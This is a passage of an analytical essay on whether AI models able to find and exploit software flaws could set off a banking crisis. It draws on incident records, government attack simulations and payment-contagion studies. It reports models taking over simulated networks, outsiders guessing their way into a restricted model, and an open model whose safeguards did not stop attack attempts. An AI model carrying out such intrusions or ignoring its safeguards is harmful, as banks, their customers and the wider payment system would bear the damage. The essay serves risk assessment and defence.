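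The estimated cost to Fortune 500 companies alone exceeded $5 billion, according to the ESRB. But Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that consumers suffered minimal harm and that no part of the financial sector was hit harder than the others. The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* credits preparation for much of this. Firms that had worked out which services mattered most, and what those services depended on, restored the most important ones first. Firms that had mapped their suppliers' suppliers quickly saw where they were exposed. The FCA had written the rules that required much of this preparation, so it had an interest in finding that they worked. It also found that some affected firms provided services to other regulated firms, which spread the disruption.

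Several factors largely unrelated to preparation also limited the harm. Only Windows machines running Falcon crashed, and some central systems did not depend on them. CrowdStrike knew what it had done and could undo it. Finextra's *Banks and payments hit by global Microsoft outage* reported its chief executive's announcement that the company had found the fault and deployed a fix. Repairing the crashed machines was still slow. Nobody had reason to think the crashes had changed account balances. The crashes happened on a Friday, so many firms had the weekend to make repairs before markets reopened.

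An attack could lack most of these advantages. The attackers could choose a worse day, interfere with the recovery, or alter records so that a bank could not trust its own ledger after restarting. Banks might also disconnect from a supplier for days because they could not tell whether it was safe. But few attackers could match the reach of that update, which CrowdStrike's customers had authorised the company to install. Someone exploiting a flaw in Windows would have to break into banks one by one, which would give those not yet attacked some warning. An attacker who took over a supplier like CrowdStrike would have the same reach as the update and would intend harm, which is why regulators worry so much about these companies.

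The outage supports the fourth premise, since one component disrupted banks on several continents at once. But it did not become a financial crisis, so even a common failure that large does not necessarily cause one.

### What European incident records show

DORA also requires financial firms to report their major technology incidents. The *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), from the three European Supervisory Authorities for banking, markets and insurance, covers the first full year of reporting. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, more than 60% of them at banks and other lenders. Failures at third parties caused 29% of the incidents. Only 10% were cybersecurity incidents, and the most common techniques were flooding a website with traffic and stealing or manipulating data.

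*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026), in the ECB's November *Financial Stability Review*, examines newer ECB figures for banks alone. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports that about a fifth of incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began at outside providers. It also reports that malicious actions accounted for a relatively small share of major incidents, and that most of those had little impact. The ECB's third-party share is lower than the agencies' 29%, perhaps because the agencies covered every kind of financial firm and also counted failures at other financial firms and at infrastructure providers.

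These percentages count reports, not separate events. Each bank disrupted by a supplier's failure has to report an incident, which the European Supervisory Authorities describe as a multiplier effect. Many small banks in the same group rely on shared systems and on the same large providers for core banking and payments, so a single failure can generate dozens of reports, and the 29% may come from a fairly small number of failures. This repeated counting makes third parties look like a more frequent source of trouble than they are, but it is also direct evidence that many banks are exposed to the same failures.

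Two events in 2025 show how one failure can disrupt many banks at once. In February a storage fault stopped the euro area's main system for large payments for about ten hours. In April a blackout hit Spain and Portugal. The big banks' data centres ran on generators throughout, but many customers could not reach their banks because the internet was down, and card terminals in shops lost power or their connection. About 8% of major incidents in 2025 affected more than ten countries.

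Even so, most incidents did little damage. Fewer than 18% affected other financial firms, and only 30 incidents, about 1%, affected more than a million transactions. The agencies left out about 15% of the incidents because they had no final report in time. Losses from outsourcing were also concentrated in a few banks in 2022. Outsourced services that were unavailable or of poor quality cost the banks that the ECB supervises €148 million that year, more than four times as much as the year before, but the ECB did not see a trend across the sector, according to InfoCom's *Οι τράπεζες της ευρωζώνης χάνουν εκατομμύρια ευρώ λόγω του IT outsourcing* (2023).

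The small share of cybersecurity incidents is weak evidence about banks' defences against rare attacks. The European Supervisory Authorities suggest it shows that the defences are working, which may be true for ordinary attacks. In the twenty-bank example with one shared component, 98% of years pass without a breach, and a decade passes without one about 82% of the time. When breaches are independent, at least one bank is breached in about a third of years. The shared component is more dangerous, but it usually produces the cleaner record. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports the ECB's observation that no cyber incident has yet become systemic in the euro-area banking system. That observation is true, but it is consistent with both arrangements.

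The ECB's data include almost six months after the announcement of Mythos Preview and show no obvious wave of attacks. This counts against the most alarming predictions from April, but it is a weak test of the premise because few people outside selected organisations could use the model during that time.

### Whether sharing a supplier makes banks safer

Banks have good reasons to share more technology. A large cloud company can afford better security staff than a small bank, and it replaces its old machines more often. Moving to one may also let banks retire some of the legacy systems that slow their repairs. The ECB argued in November that large providers also have an advantage in AI, because they often have privileged access to the most capable models and know how to use them. Project Glasswing supports this argument. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological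 disruption in cyber security* (2026) notes that American technology, security and open-source firms were among the few with early access, while euro-area banks had none.

Suppose the twenty banks all move to one provider that is ten times better defended, with a 0.2% chance of a breach each year. The expected number of banks breached each year falls from 0.4 to 0.04. But about once in 500 years all twenty fail together, which would almost never have happened before. Over the same 500 years, the old arrangement would have produced about 200 separate breaches. The move increases the total harm only if one failure of all twenty banks does more harm than 200 failures of single banks, which means more than ten times as much harm per bank.

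Twenty banks that fail together might well do ten times as much harm per bank as one bank failing alone, since customers of a single failed bank can use another. But an individual bank has little reason to consider this when choosing a provider, because it gets the full benefit of the better provider while the extra danger falls mostly on everyone else. Adrian and colleagues similarly argue that governments should be involved because private firms have too little incentive to manage cyber risk adequately.

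A shared supplier can also repair a flaw for all its customers at once. A cloud provider, for example, can patch its own servers in a night without the banks that use them having to install anything. This addresses much of the worry about slow repairs and patch overload, but not for software that each bank runs itself.

The CrowdStrike outage spread because the supplier could quickly update all its customers' machines. The FCA now advises firms to test updates before installing them and to consider releasing them to one group of users at a time. If a firm first sends an update to a twentieth of its machines, a bad update will crash only those. But if the update fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the rest stay vulnerable while the firm checks that the update is safe.

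## Who could use such a model against banks, and who could defend with it

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, so the alarm in April also depended on the fifth premise, that attackers would soon have the same capability. They could gain access to Mythos Preview itself, use a rival company's model, or download a model that anyone may run.

### The unauthorised access in April

Some outsiders were using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a private group on the chat service Discord that gathers information about unreleased AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that they gained access partly because one member was a third-party contractor. According to The Next Web, they apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses, and later gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating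 a report of access through a supplier's systems.

The group had misused a supplier's access, which is less serious than stealing the model. They could send requests to the model, but Anthropic could in principle cut them off. Someone who copied the model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that make it work, could run it anywhere for as long as they liked. The incident is good evidence that people outside the approved organisations can gain access, though it reveals little about how well Anthropic guards the weights. The number of possible routes to access has also grown, because by June Anthropic had expanded the programme from about 50 organisations to about 200, each with its own staff and contractors.

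### What small models could already do

Attackers may not need Mythos Preview to find flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, which Fort published within two days of the announcement, describes testing small, cheap models on some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Anyone can download several of these models. Fort's company, AISLE, has a commercial interest in the result because it runs its own system for finding flaws, which can use many different models.

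Fort took the single function that contained the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, explained what the function did, and asked eight models to look for vulnerabilities. All eight found the flaw. The smallest cost 11 cents per million *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. But only one of the eight worked out the full chain of errors in the OpenBSD flaw, and another described the code as robust.

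Recognising a flaw in a single function is much easier than finding it among the thousands of functions in a whole program. The models Fort tested also had hints, such as a suggestion to consider numbers that wrap round. After a reader pointed out that one model still reported a flaw in the patched FreeBSD code, Fort tested the models again on both versions. They found the flaw in the unpatched code every time. But of the six models that were tested on the patched code three times, only one correctly labelled it safe in every run, and three were wrong in every run.

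False alarms add a lot of work to a large search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them contain a flaw. A model that flags all 10, along with half of the sound functions, produces about 5,000 alarms, of which one in 500 is real. If it flags all 10 but only 1% of the sound functions, it produces about 110 alarms, of which one in 11 is real.

Later work partly closed this gap. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a simple program that uses small models to scan an entire codebase without being told where to look. The program detected the same FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. In August, APNIC Blog's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reported that a researcher had found zero-days with older Claude models and with GLM 5.1, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

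The small models did less well at planning an attack. The FreeBSD flaw gave an attacker room for about 304 bytes of instructions, but Mythos Preview's exploit needed more than 1,000, so Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 requests. None of the models Fort tested suggested this, though several proposed other approaches that looked plausible. Fort did not check whether those would work, and the models had no tools to try them.

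*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that sceptics widely cited Fort's first test as evidence that people had overstated Mythos's abilities. The test is a fair argument against the idea that only Mythos could find such flaws, but it offers banks little reassurance. If cheap models can find serious flaws, withholding Mythos Preview mainly denies attackers its skill at writing exploits.

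### From one flaw to a break-in

An attacker who wants to send money out of a bank usually needs far more than one flaw. She might start by taking over an employee's computer with an exploit or a stolen password. Then she has to map the network, find other people's passwords, log in to a server, gain administrator rights, and reach a machine that can submit payments. She also has to learn how the bank approves payments, and do all this before the security team stops her.

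Small gains in reliability make a large difference over so many steps. If an attack has 32 steps and the attacker gets one try at each, raising the chance of success per step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from 19% to 72%.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a 32-step attack of this kind, called The Last Ones. The target is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates an expert would need 20 hours to take over. The first row of the table comes from the ESRB, which reported that models released at the end of 2025 completed an average of 34% of the test.

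| Model | Date | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from the end of 2025 | late 2025 | about 11 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | none |
| Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | not given | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

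The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Models also get further with more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper describing the test, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time the computing budget grew by the same multiple, the models completed roughly the same number of extra steps, with no sign of a ceiling. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore partly make up for it by paying for more computing power.

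### Rival models and open models

GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and did about as well in AISI's first comparison. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some of the early tests used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and found that the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Anthropic therefore had a lead, but a bank could not have counted on it for more than a few months.

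A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. Two months after the April announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview, but with more safeguards. When its filters flag a request about cybersecurity, a less capable Claude Opus model answers instead. If the filters work, the public has a Mythos-class model without most of the ability that caused the alarm. The official attack simulations don't test whether the filters work, because the evaluators switch such safeguards off to measure what a model can do.

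*Open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to control because users can remove the safeguards and run the models without monitoring, and the developer can't take them back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Open models can also be cheaper to run. A full-length run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

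A lag of 4 to 7 months from April would have put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November. AISI warned against such forecasts because it had measured the lag behind models released before the jump in April. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. The July results were mixed. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model took over the simulated network once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. But on ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, it did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average.

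By the summer, an open model could sometimes carry out a long attack on a weak network but was still poor at writing the hardest exploits. This partly supports the fifth premise and suggests that the skills officials worried about in April will not all reach attackers at the same time.

### How closely the tests resemble a bank

The Last Ones test does not closely resemble an attack on a well-defended bank. The model starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in, and the designers made sure the attack could be completed. No security team is watching, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

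A harder test followed on 1 December. AISI had built Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger controls and no planted route, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

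This answers part of the objection to the first test. The models had to find their own way through a network whose machines had automated protection, and they built tools and ran experiments to do it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar improvement on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol at 14%.

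Part of the objection still holds. Zero Energy had no people responding to alarms, AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for passwords, and the machines lacked patches from September onwards. A set-up error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the researchers as saying that the models began "from a position of assumed compromise".

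Other differences could make a real bank easier to attack. The simulated network was small, with no real users to deceive and none of the old systems that banks accumulate. Many live networks may be less secure than the simulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, a technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He expects open models to match the two Astra models during 2027.

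Smaller lenders and suppliers are therefore probably more vulnerable than a large bank with a good security team. Their networks, which often have nobody monitoring them at night, look much more like the ones in these tests.

### The Binance theft and the case for ordinary methods

Many attackers don't need a clever exploit, because they can trick an employee or log in with a stolen password. If most attacks on financial firms work this way, a model that finds software flaws changes less than the April warnings implied. The largest known theft from a financial firm since those warnings supports this objection.

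On 29 October 2026 attackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it. The attack had begun in June, when an engineer who worked on Binance's digital wallets downloaded a tampered software tool. A person familiar with the incident told Reuters that an online advertisement had made the tampered version appear above the genuine one in search results, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interview and Malicious Ad* (2026). Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's passwords, but by then the attackers had learned what the engineer did and who else worked on the wallets.

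In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. The engineer had interviews with a fake company, including a video meeting with its supposed chief executive, and then downloaded a coding assignment that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet engineers' computers. One of these had permission to install new programs on the wallet systems, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). Nine days later the attackers used stolen login details to install a program that sent out the money. They emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes.

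Binance called the malware "zero-day", according to ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*. Here the term means that security programs did not yet recognise the malware, and does not imply an unknown flaw in anyone's software. ITPro also wrote that the attackers exploited a flaw in the victim's internal AI tool, while The Block wrote only that they used the tool. Either way, faster patching of Windows or Linux would probably not have stopped the theft.

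Yet the theft required technical skill as well as deception. The fake interview gave the attackers access to one engineer's computer, and they still had to get from there to the wallets. AISI's simulations measure that later stage, since the model starts with access to the network. Someone who can trick an employee but doesn't know what to do next could use a model for the rest.

The ESRB makes this argument in general terms. It expects AI to let groups that could not run advanced operations before attack specific institutions on a low budget. This is a good reply to the objection, but so far it is inferred from what models do alone. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models help a human attacker. The group behind the Binance theft already had skill and patience, so its success is little evidence of what less capable criminals can now do.

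A cryptocurrency exchange is also easier to steal from than a bank in some respects, because a thief can move cryptocurrency within minutes, at any hour, to an address that nobody else controls. Binance still froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. In the mildest of the ESRB's three hypothetical scenarios, criminals with advanced models do catastrophic damage to several cryptocurrency firms while most banks suffer only minor losses. Binance is the kind of firm attacked in that scenario, but its case is not evidence that attackers used such models.

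Engadget reported in December that an AI-powered hack had disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. The department is not a financial firm, though it pays benefits and state pensions to millions of people. The ECB's incident records up to September show no comparable wave of attacks on euro-area banks.

### Defenders without the model

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, but only some defenders got one. A Discord group got access before CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, according to Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026).

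Europe had less access than the United States. According to the ESRB, early access to Mythos Preview and to OpenAI's restricted cyber model went mainly to American institutions, then to those in a few other non-EU countries. A later expansion included some EU institutions but did not reach every member state, and euro-area banks still did not have Mythos in July.

On 12 June, three days after the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US government cited national security and told Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from both models. In response, Anthropic suspended both models for all customers. It began restoring Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June, and the government lifted the restriction on 30 June. The ESRB's note, though dated July, still describes access as revoked.

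The suspension lasted less than three weeks and probably did little lasting harm to banks' defences. It matters more as a precedent, because a bank that relies on one American model to find flaws can lose access overnight for reasons unrelated to the bank. The ESRB thinks governments could permanently classify such models as dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, and control their export as they once did with encryption. It also thinks access could become a source of political leverage. The June order would not have affected an attacker who had already downloaded an open model.

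Banks without Mythos can find many of the same flaws with other models, so a bank in Frankfurt or Madrid had good reason to start searching in April with whatever models it could get. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage is mostly that it produces fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. A large bank can partly make up for not having Mythos by using staff to check the reports. A small bank may have only a handful of people to do that, so it would gain the most from Mythos, but it is among the least likely to have access.

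Defence is also harder for small banks to afford. The ESRB points out that some of the costs are fixed, such as licences for security tools, specialist staff and dealings with regulators. A hypothetical programme costing €2 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue at a bank that earns €10 billion and 4% at one that earns €50 million.

Fable 5 helps such banks less than its wide availability suggests. A filter can't easily tell a bank employee testing the bank's own software from a criminal who has stolen a copy, since both may ask the same question. When the filter flags the request, both get an answer from the weaker model. Small banks might do better by pooling resources. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry schemes so that firms can use advanced models together, and many small banks already share the suppliers whose software most needs checking.

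## How a cyber incident could become a financial crisis

The sixth premise is that damage from a cyber incident can spread, first to banks that nobody attacked and then to the wider economy. Economists were studying how this might happen years before Mythos Preview.

The IMF's *Cyber Risk* (2024), by Barbosa, Chen and colleagues, names three ways an incident at one institution could endanger the system. People may lose confidence, the institution may provide a service that nobody else can, or its links to other firms may pass the damage on. The ESRB (2020) had already found from its own scenarios that loss of confidence plays a key role. According to Finadium's *ESRB publishes report on systemic cyberattacks*, the board put the tipping point where important institutions stop lending because they are unwilling, rather than technically unable, to do so. A bank that doubts it will be repaid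 may hold back for much longer than one that only needs to get its computers working again.

Finadium's *ESRB* describes a related model that divides an incident into four phases: the circumstances beforehand, the initial shock, the amplification of that shock, and the systemic event. Failures that spread only through firms' operations may be felt across the whole system. But on the evidence available in 2020, a systemic event also required a loss of confidence or financial trouble that spreads between firms. Whether an incident becomes systemic therefore depends almost entirely on the amplification phase.

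### When a bank cannot send payments

Banks make large payments to each other from accounts at the central bank. American banks use Fedwire, a payment system that the Federal Reserve runs, and the money in their Federal Reserve accounts is called reserves. Banks rely heavily on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) gives the example of a bank that has $50 in reserves, expects $100 from each of two other banks, and has to pay out $200. If one of the two can't send its payment, the bank has only $150. Unless it finds another $50, it will pay another bank late, and that bank may then run short too.

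A bank disabled by a cyberattack still receives money, because Fedwire credits its account when a sender's request arrives, whether or not the bank's computers are working. It takes in cash all day and pays none out. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, call such a bank a "liquidity black hole", where liquidity means money available to spend at once.

Their study, written at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is a "pre-mortem", an examination of a disaster before it happens. They took the real Fedwire payments for each of the 250 business days of 2018, removed everything that one of the five most active banks had sent that day, and worked out how much every other bank would have had left in the evening. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves fell below

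*b* = *r̄* − 2*σ*,

where *r̄* is its average end-of-day balance over the previous 30 days and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the balance normally varies. If a bank usually ends the day with $10 billion and the standard deviation is $1 billion, it counts as impaired below $8 billion.

On average, the outage impaired 6% of banks, but these held 38% of the banking system's assets, not counting the attacked bank. The share of assets was so high because the banks that receive the most money from a very large bank are mostly very large too. In the journal version (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), that share of assets averages 31%.

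These percentages include banks that are unusually short of cash but can still make payments, such as one with $7.9 billion when it usually has $10 billion. The simulation assumes that the attacked bank sends no payments, that other banks keep paying as usual, and that nobody lends to the banks that are short. It therefore measures how far a shortage would spread if nobody responded to it.

If the bank stays down for five days, 37% of institutions end up with a balance below zero. Bringing all the impaired banks back to their thresholds would take $122 billion on the first day and about $1 trillion by the fifth.

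In another version, banks react to the shortage by hoarding. Each one stops paying for the day once its outflows exceed its inflows by more than they ever did in 2018. This raises the number of impaired banks only slightly, but the missed payments total more than 2.5 times a day's US GDP. Fedwire carries more than 30 times a day's GDP on an ordinary day, so the disruption is less severe than the comparison with GDP suggests. Excluding the attacked bank, the missed payments average about three quarters of a day's GDP. Most of them are transfers between financial firms, and a smaller part are wages and suppliers' bills.

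An attacker can also do more damage by choosing the day. Anyone can look up which dates have heavier payments, and an attack on one of them would do about 11% more damage than average. An intruder who had studied the target bank's own payment patterns could do 25% more, and an attack on the worst possible day would do 63% more.

In another simulation, a service provider with several large and medium-sized clients fails, and the impaired banks, including those clients, hold 60% of the system's assets. A separate simulation found that a well-chosen group of banks with under $10 billion in assets each could have pushed one of the five giants below its threshold on 23 of the 250 days. Including small branches of foreign banks raises the figure to 180 days. Smaller banks are probably easier to break into, so a giant's own defences don't fully protect it.

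### A real attack on a technology provider

Kotidis and Schreft, who work at the Federal Reserve Board, had data from an actual attack that lasted several days. It hit a company that supplies banks with core services, including their connection to Fedwire. Kotidis and Schreft do not disclose the company's name or the dates of the attack. When the company discovered the intruders, it took its systems offline, and more than 50 client banks lost their usual way of sending payments.

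On the first day, those clients sent 81% fewer payments than a week earlier. Some of that drop might have had other causes, so Kotidis and Schreft compared the clients' payments with other banks' payments to the same recipient on the same day. By that measure, the attack reduced the number of the clients' payments by 33% and their value by 46%.

The clients could fall back on slower methods, either entering payments on a website or telephoning the Fed, which usually accepts three payments per call. They sent the biggest payments later in the day, and the Fed kept Fedwire open into the evening for them. Even so, only 74% of clients sent any payment on the first day, compared with 93% normally. By the last day, the provider had restored service to some clients, which cut that day's disruption by more than half.

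The shortage spread to banks that had never used the provider. Small banks, particularly those with low reserves, became more likely to borrow from the Fed. Larger banks borrowed in the market, and the largest drew on their reserves. These banks then sent nearly all of their own payments, some in the evening, so the shortage spread no further. The later version by Kotidis and Schreft (2025) adds that large banks coped better.

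On the worst day, the attack disrupted 0.32% of the value of all Fedwire payments, far less than the pre-mortem might suggest. The main reason is that the client banks normally send only 0.7% of Fedwire's total, so even stopping all their payments would have disrupted only that much. The five most active banks send nearly half. The study is good evidence that shortages spread from bank to bank and that simple workarounds prevent much of the damage. It is weaker evidence about an outage at a giant bank, which would have far too many payments to read over the telephone three at a time.

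### When nobody trusts the records

A bank can recover from an outage by getting its computers running again, but if an attacker has altered its records, it may still not know what it owes to whom.

Suppose an intruder spends three months changing balances and transaction histories at a large bank before staff notice. They can't simply restore last night's backup, because it contains the same false entries. They have to go back to a copy from before the break-in and re-enter three months of transactions, checking each against the records of other banks and of customers. Until they finish, the bank can't safely let people withdraw money, since some of the balances are wrong. It also can't easily recall payments it made on false information, because a Fedwire payment is final. Three months is plausible. Eisenbach and colleagues cite a 2020 industry report in which financial firms took more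 than half a year on average to identify a breach.

The ESRB's 2020 report treated this as the most likely route to a crisis of trust. Finextra's *ESRB warns cyber threats pose systemic risk* quotes its example, a "perceived irrecoverable destruction, alteration or encryption of account balances" at one or several institutions. The loss need only be perceived, because customers who believe their savings have vanished will behave the same way whether or not the bank can eventually recover the data.

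The pre-mortem roughly estimates other banks' losses if the payments missing after a one-day outage never arrived because nobody could establish who was owed what. A bank at the 95th percentile of those affected would lose the equivalent of 37% of its core capital. The assumption that the payments would never arrive is extreme, since both sides of a payment normally keep records of it.

American banks have prepared for part of this problem through Sheltered Harbor, an industry scheme that keeps data in a central store so that accounts can survive a catastrophic attack on a bank. It covered about 70% of US deposit accounts in 2019, according to *Cyber Runs* (Duffie and Younger, 2019). The stored copy helps most when an attacker destroys or encrypts the live data, and less when the attacker changes the data slowly and secretly, because the bank may copy those changes into the store.

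### Withdrawals from banks that nobody attacked

Duffie and Younger describe a bank run in which depositors withdraw their money because a cyber attack could lock them out of it, rather than because they think the bank may go bust. A company that keeps its payroll money at a bank and needs it on Friday moves the money as soon as it hears of an attack, even if the bank is sound.

A bank may face a run even if the attack was on some other bank. News that Bank A is in trouble is a reason to think Bank B may be under attack too, particularly if both use the same software. And a depositor at Bank B who isn't worried about hackers may still worry that other depositors will withdraw their money. Something similar happened in 2008, when investors pulled money out of money market funds after one fund lost money on its loans to Lehman Brothers. Most of the withdrawals were from funds with no significant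 exposure to Lehman.

Eisenbach and colleagues point out that a run on a bank may be weaker if a cyberattack has stopped the bank from paying anyone. People rush to withdraw from a failing bank because those who come first get paid, and nobody gains by being first when the bank can't pay. The run could instead start at banks that still work, or in parts of the attacked bank's business that the hackers never reached.

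Duffie and Younger examined twelve large American banks as of late 2018 to see whether they could survive such a run. Together the banks held more than $2.8 trillion in deposits from companies, funds and other institutions, which can withdraw their money faster than households can. The banks' reserves, government bonds and other easily sold assets covered about 78% of those deposits. Duffie and Younger then tested an average large commercial bank against three 30-day runs, with most withdrawals at the start.

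| Run | Share of these deposits withdrawn | Result for the average large bank |
|---|---|---|
| The run that regulators plan for | about 24% | enough cash throughout |
| Adverse cyber run | 50% | enough cash throughout |
| Severe cyber run | 75% | moderate shortfalls, which it could cover by borrowing against its bonds |

So the largest banks would probably not run out of money. But Duffie and Younger call their assumptions crude, and nobody has seen a real cyber run to check them against. Custody banks, which hold securities for other investors, had cover of only about 50%. Lenders might also refuse to lend even against government bonds if they feared an attack would freeze their cash.

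Duffie and Younger were more worried about where the money would go. Many depositors would choose funds that hold short-term government debt, which are safe but have no direct connection to the payment system. Companies used about $1.8 trillion of the deposits for daily business, such as paying staff and settling trades. If a large part of that moved into funds that can't process payrolls, depositors would lose no money, but the economy could still slow because payments were not getting through. Duffie and Younger suggested an emergency payment bank that the authorities could activate to keep money moving between important financial firms.

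### Clearing and settlement systems

The ESRB considers financial market infrastructures particularly vulnerable because they are harder to replace than a single bank.

One service they provide is *netting*. If one bank owes another $100 and is owed $90 in return, a netting system lets them settle with a single payment of $10. Without it, they have to send $190 in total. Two such systems are CHIPS, which handles large dollar payments, and CLS, which settles currency trades. In 2018 each processed about $1.7 trillion a day.

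If one of these systems failed, banks could send the same payments over Fedwire, but they would need far more cash because they would lose the netting. Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that without CHIPS, the average member's extra payments would be about twice its normal Fedwire total and three times its reserves, and that without CLS, they would be about 1.3 times the normal total and twice the reserves.

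How long such a system is down matters a great deal. When the euro area's large-payment system failed in February 2025, it was back within about ten hours, and banks could expect their payments to go through once it was running. They could not have been sure of that if an attack had altered the system's records.

### Why capital does not repair a broken system

Since 2008, regulators have made banks safer mostly by requiring more capital and more liquid assets. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, and it takes the first losses. If a bank with €10 billion of capital loses €1 billion to hackers, it has €9 billion left and its depositors are safe. But if the same attack has corrupted the bank's ledger, customers may be unable to use their cards despite the remaining capital. The bank can spend some of that capital on engineers and compensation, but checking millions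 of transactions still takes time.

More capital still helps, since depositors have less reason to panic about a bank that can clearly afford its losses. But capital rules can't restore a service, and the ECB has acknowledged that the tools regulators use to protect the financial system as a whole have limited capacity to deal with cyber risk. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest measures that give banks time to recover, such as closing banks while staff restore the systems (a bank holiday) or temporarily suspending rules that a disabled bank can't follow. A bank holiday, however, also stops payments at healthy banks.

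### The attacks on ION and ICBC

Two ransomware attacks in 2023 came close enough to the centre of the financial system to test these ideas. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

The attack on the British business of ION, the derivatives software supplier, began at the end of January. According to press reports quoted by Kotidis and Schreft, several European and American firms had to process trades by hand. One broker, StoneX, could not run its usual checks on payment and transfer requests, which delayed its clearing services.

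On 8 November, ransomware hit the American arm of ICBC, China's largest bank. The American arm could not clear trades in US government bonds, and the disruption reached the wider bond market. Barbosa and colleagues illustrate the disruption with data on failed deliveries, in which a seller doesn't hand over a bond, or a buyer doesn't receive one, by the agreed time.

In both cases a problem at one company spread to others, which is one of the IMF's three channels. The other two, a lack of substitutes and a loss of confidence, played little part. ION's clients could have their own staff do the work, though slowly, and the clearing houses kept running. ICBC's unit was one of many firms that clear bond trades, and others could handle new business while it was down. When a delivery fails, the bond usually arrives late but the trade still stands. There was little doubt about who owned what, because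 the other party to each trade had its own record, and depositors had no reason to rush to withdraw their money.

The two attacks were also nine months apart. Staff at a broker can process one supplier's trades by hand for a week, but they would struggle if three suppliers failed together. Other clearing firms could take on ICBC's business because they were working normally. If ransomware had hit several clearing firms in the same week through the same flaw, each would have had fewer substitutes, and traders would have wondered which firm would be hit next.

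### The IMF's warning and three invented scenarios

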